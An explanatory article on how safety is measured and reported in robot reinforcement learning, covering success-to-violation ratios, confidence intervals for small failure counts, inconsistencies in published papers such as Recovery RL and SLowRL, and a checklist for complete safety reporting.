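A method can have three times another's ratio of successes to crashes and still have about half as many crashes, rather than a third as many. For example, a method with 59 successes and 29 crashes has a ratio of about 2, while one with 89 successes and 14 crashes has a ratio of about 6.

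Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method to maximise the ratio of successes to violations, which is fair as long as readers weigh the two in the same way. They also plot total successes and total violations separately. However, their reward curves leave out episodes with violations, so a method with many violations can look better in them than it was.

### Why Recovery RL's advantage fell from 12-fold to 3-fold

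An early version of the Recovery RL paper reported that the method balanced successes and violations 12 times more efficiently than the next best one on the real surgical robot. The later version gives a factor of 3. The two figures come from different experiments:

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| What the arm had to avoid | An invisible zone in the middle of the workspace | 3D-printed obstacles |
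| How the system detected a violation | Position calculated from the robot's joints | A neural network that used motor currents and joint positions |
| Recorded steps for pretraining | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Reported advantage | 12-fold | 3-fold |

The later version moved the first experiment to its supplement and made the obstacle task its main hardware test. The two figures therefore come from different tasks, and the lower one does not correct the higher one. The researchers do not explain in either version why they changed the task. Physical obstacles are the more convincing test because a robot can enter an invisible zone without damaging anything.

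In both versions, the "next best" method on hardware was the better of two alternatives, compared with six in simulation. The two detectors could also make different mistakes. Thananjeyan and colleagues mention in the early version that slack and friction in the cables can make the calculated position slightly inaccurate, which matters near the edge of a forbidden zone.

In simulation, the largest advantage also fell, from 80-fold to 20-fold, while the number of training runs per method rose from three to ten. One secondary result shows how misleading three runs can be. In the block task with a moving arm, the early version reported that the learned recovery network was active in 94% of violations, with a standard error of about one percentage point. The later version reported 55%, with the same listed risk threshold and discount. Other details of the experiment may have changed, but nothing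 in the early standard error suggested that the figure could fall this far.

SafeExplorer's headline figures stayed fairly steady when its developers doubled the number of runs. An earlier abstract, listed on Elham Daneshmand's profile at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, reports 233, 48 and 26 times fewer falls than standard training on three simulated robots, based on five runs each. With ten runs each, the factors are 255, 43 and 21.

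### How much a small count can tell

Four falls in 115 minutes is a rate of 2.1 per hour. If falls occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of averages that would make four falls reasonably likely, is 1.09 to 10.24 falls in 115 minutes, or 0.6 to 5.3 per hour. The true rate could therefore be less than a third of the measured rate or more than twice as high.

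The example is based on the quadruped that learned with a recovery controller. Yang and colleagues report fewer than five falls, so four is the highest count that fits. Here the choice of time matters as much as the statistics. On their project website, they distinguish data collection from total hardware time, which includes walking back to the start but not battery changes. The 115 minutes are the hardware time of the balancing task alone. The other two tasks, in which the robot never fell, took 94 and 87 minutes. If the robot fell four times, the possible rates are:

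| Time counted | Minutes | Falls per hour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection, balancing task | 28 | 8.6 | 2.3 to 21.9 |
| Hardware time, balancing task | 115 | 2.1 | 0.6 to 5.3 |
| Hardware time, all three tasks | 296 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.1 |

The same four falls can give rates that differ tenfold. The first row best describes the risk while the balancing policy was learning. The last row describes how often someone supervising the whole project would have seen a fall.

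A count of zero also leaves room for a substantial risk. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a team would therefore need about 3,000 clean trials, or 100 hours of testing at two minutes per trial. The same rule applies to time, so the walking tasks' record of no falls in about three hours is compatible with a true rate as high as one fall per hour.

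Comparing two methods takes even more data. Suppose a robot falls eight times with one method and four times with another over the same number of hours. If the methods were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 39% of the time. With 40 and 20 falls, the chance would be about 1%. Safe methods are harder to compare because they produce few events.

These calculations assume independent events, but events during training are not independent. One bad policy update can cause several falls in a row, and a robot that has learned to walk falls less often than it did at the start, so the intervals above are usually too narrow. Repeating the whole training run shows how much the count varies between runs, which a single long run cannot show.

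### SLowRL's inconsistent counts

The March 2026 version of *SLowRL* shows how hard it can be to recover a basic safety result from a paper. Its text and its table agree on the trotting task, where the method had no failures, but not on jumping. The figures are average failures per training run, over four runs:

| Method on the jumping task | In the text | In the table |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning without the safety filter | "x" | 69.0 |
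| Full fine-tuning with the safety filter | 27 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0 | 2.0 |

The "x" appears to be an unfilled placeholder. An average of 2.0 over four runs means eight failures, which contradicts the "zero-failure rate across all seeds" claimed in the text. The abstract makes the weaker claim of near-zero violations. Another passage describes the failure count as low, at under 20, but the table lists 69.0.

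If the table is right, SLowRL reduced failures by about 89% compared with full fine-tuning under the same filter, which would still be a large improvement. But a robot that fails twice per training run needs different precautions from one that never fails, and eight failures are compatible with a true average of about 0.9 to 3.9 per run.

The experiments include transfer between two simulators and training on a real Unitree Go2, and the table also doesn't show which of these produced the failures. The counts probably come from simulation, because the table includes trotting while the section on real-world results covers only jumping, and 69 failures per run over four runs would mean 276 failures on expensive hardware. "Failure" also covers falls, collisions and joint-limit violations, which can differ greatly in severity.

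Mila also lists a rewritten abstract that presents SLowRL as a method for continual fine-tuning, so its developers may have revised the results since March. The zero-failure claim for jumping should not be used as evidence of safety on hardware until they publish consistent counts.

### Events outside the count

Most counts begin when the final training run begins. By then, the robot may already have had many failures.

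Recovery RL's results leave out the violations that the researchers caused on purpose to train its critic. In one simulated navigation task, the version with a recovery network had no violations while learning, but its pretraining data contained 778 violating steps. Deliberate violations can be gentler than accidental ones. For example, an early version of the paper suggests tipping a glass over slowly instead of knocking it off a table. But the contacts still happen, and recording the robot data for that version took about three hours. Similarly, Daneshmand and colleagues note that methods that learn only from recorded data add no falls of their own, but collecting that data may have involved failures.

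A robot may have to fall many times before its recovery policy learns to prevent falls. Counting those falls removes most of SafeExplorer's advantage. They matter to a team that has to train a recovery controller on the robot, but a team that already has a good one can ignore them.

When tuning a method, researchers often try several settings and publish the results of the best one. On their website, Yang and colleagues show failures in the balancing task with looser takeover limits, under which the recovery controller started too late to spread the robot's feet. They don't say there whether their count of fewer than five falls includes these failures. When a method is sensitive to its settings, tuning it on hardware could cause more crashes than the final run.

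**Near misses.** Suppose two carts each stop 100 times without touching the wall. One always stops at least 20 cm away, while the other often stops within 2 cm. Both have zero violations, but a 5 cm sensor error would make only the second crash. Near misses happen more often than crashes, so counting them can also show a difference between two methods sooner.

A count of constraint violations doesn't include a motor that wears out after 400 hours or a screw that someone tightens between runs, because neither breaks a constraint. Laboratories often care most about repair time and replaced parts, which a maintenance log would record.

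### What a complete report would contain

Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed their cost rate partly so that papers would report safety throughout training, not only at the end. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues address real robots in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024). They criticise papers that give a success rate with little information about the number of trials, the starting conditions or the failures. They recommend describing the experimental conditions, using several measures, analysing the results statistically and explaining how the robot failed. Their advice concerns tests of learned policies, but it applies equally well to training.

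For safety during training, a complete report would include:

- The definition of each violation, the sensor or person that detected it, and how reliable that detection was.
- Separate counts for simulation, training on the robot and tests of the finished policy.
- The raw number of events in every run, with the number of episodes, the data collection time and the total hardware time.
- The severity of each event, such as impact speed, peak force or damaged parts.
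- The reward or success rate that the robot had reached by the time of those counts.
- Takeovers by people and by recovery policies, and how many of them failed.
- Violations before the main run, including those from data collection, tuning and training the safety system.
- The smallest safety margins, repairs and replaced parts.
- A confidence interval for each rate, including rates based on zero events.

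Most of this information can be collected without extra experiments. The robot's logs already contain the times, forces and takeovers, and researchers can record repairs in a spreadsheet. Tuning runs are probably the hardest to report, because researchers often don't treat them as part of the experiment and may not keep the data. Researchers can include these runs by starting the count when the robot is first switched on for the project.
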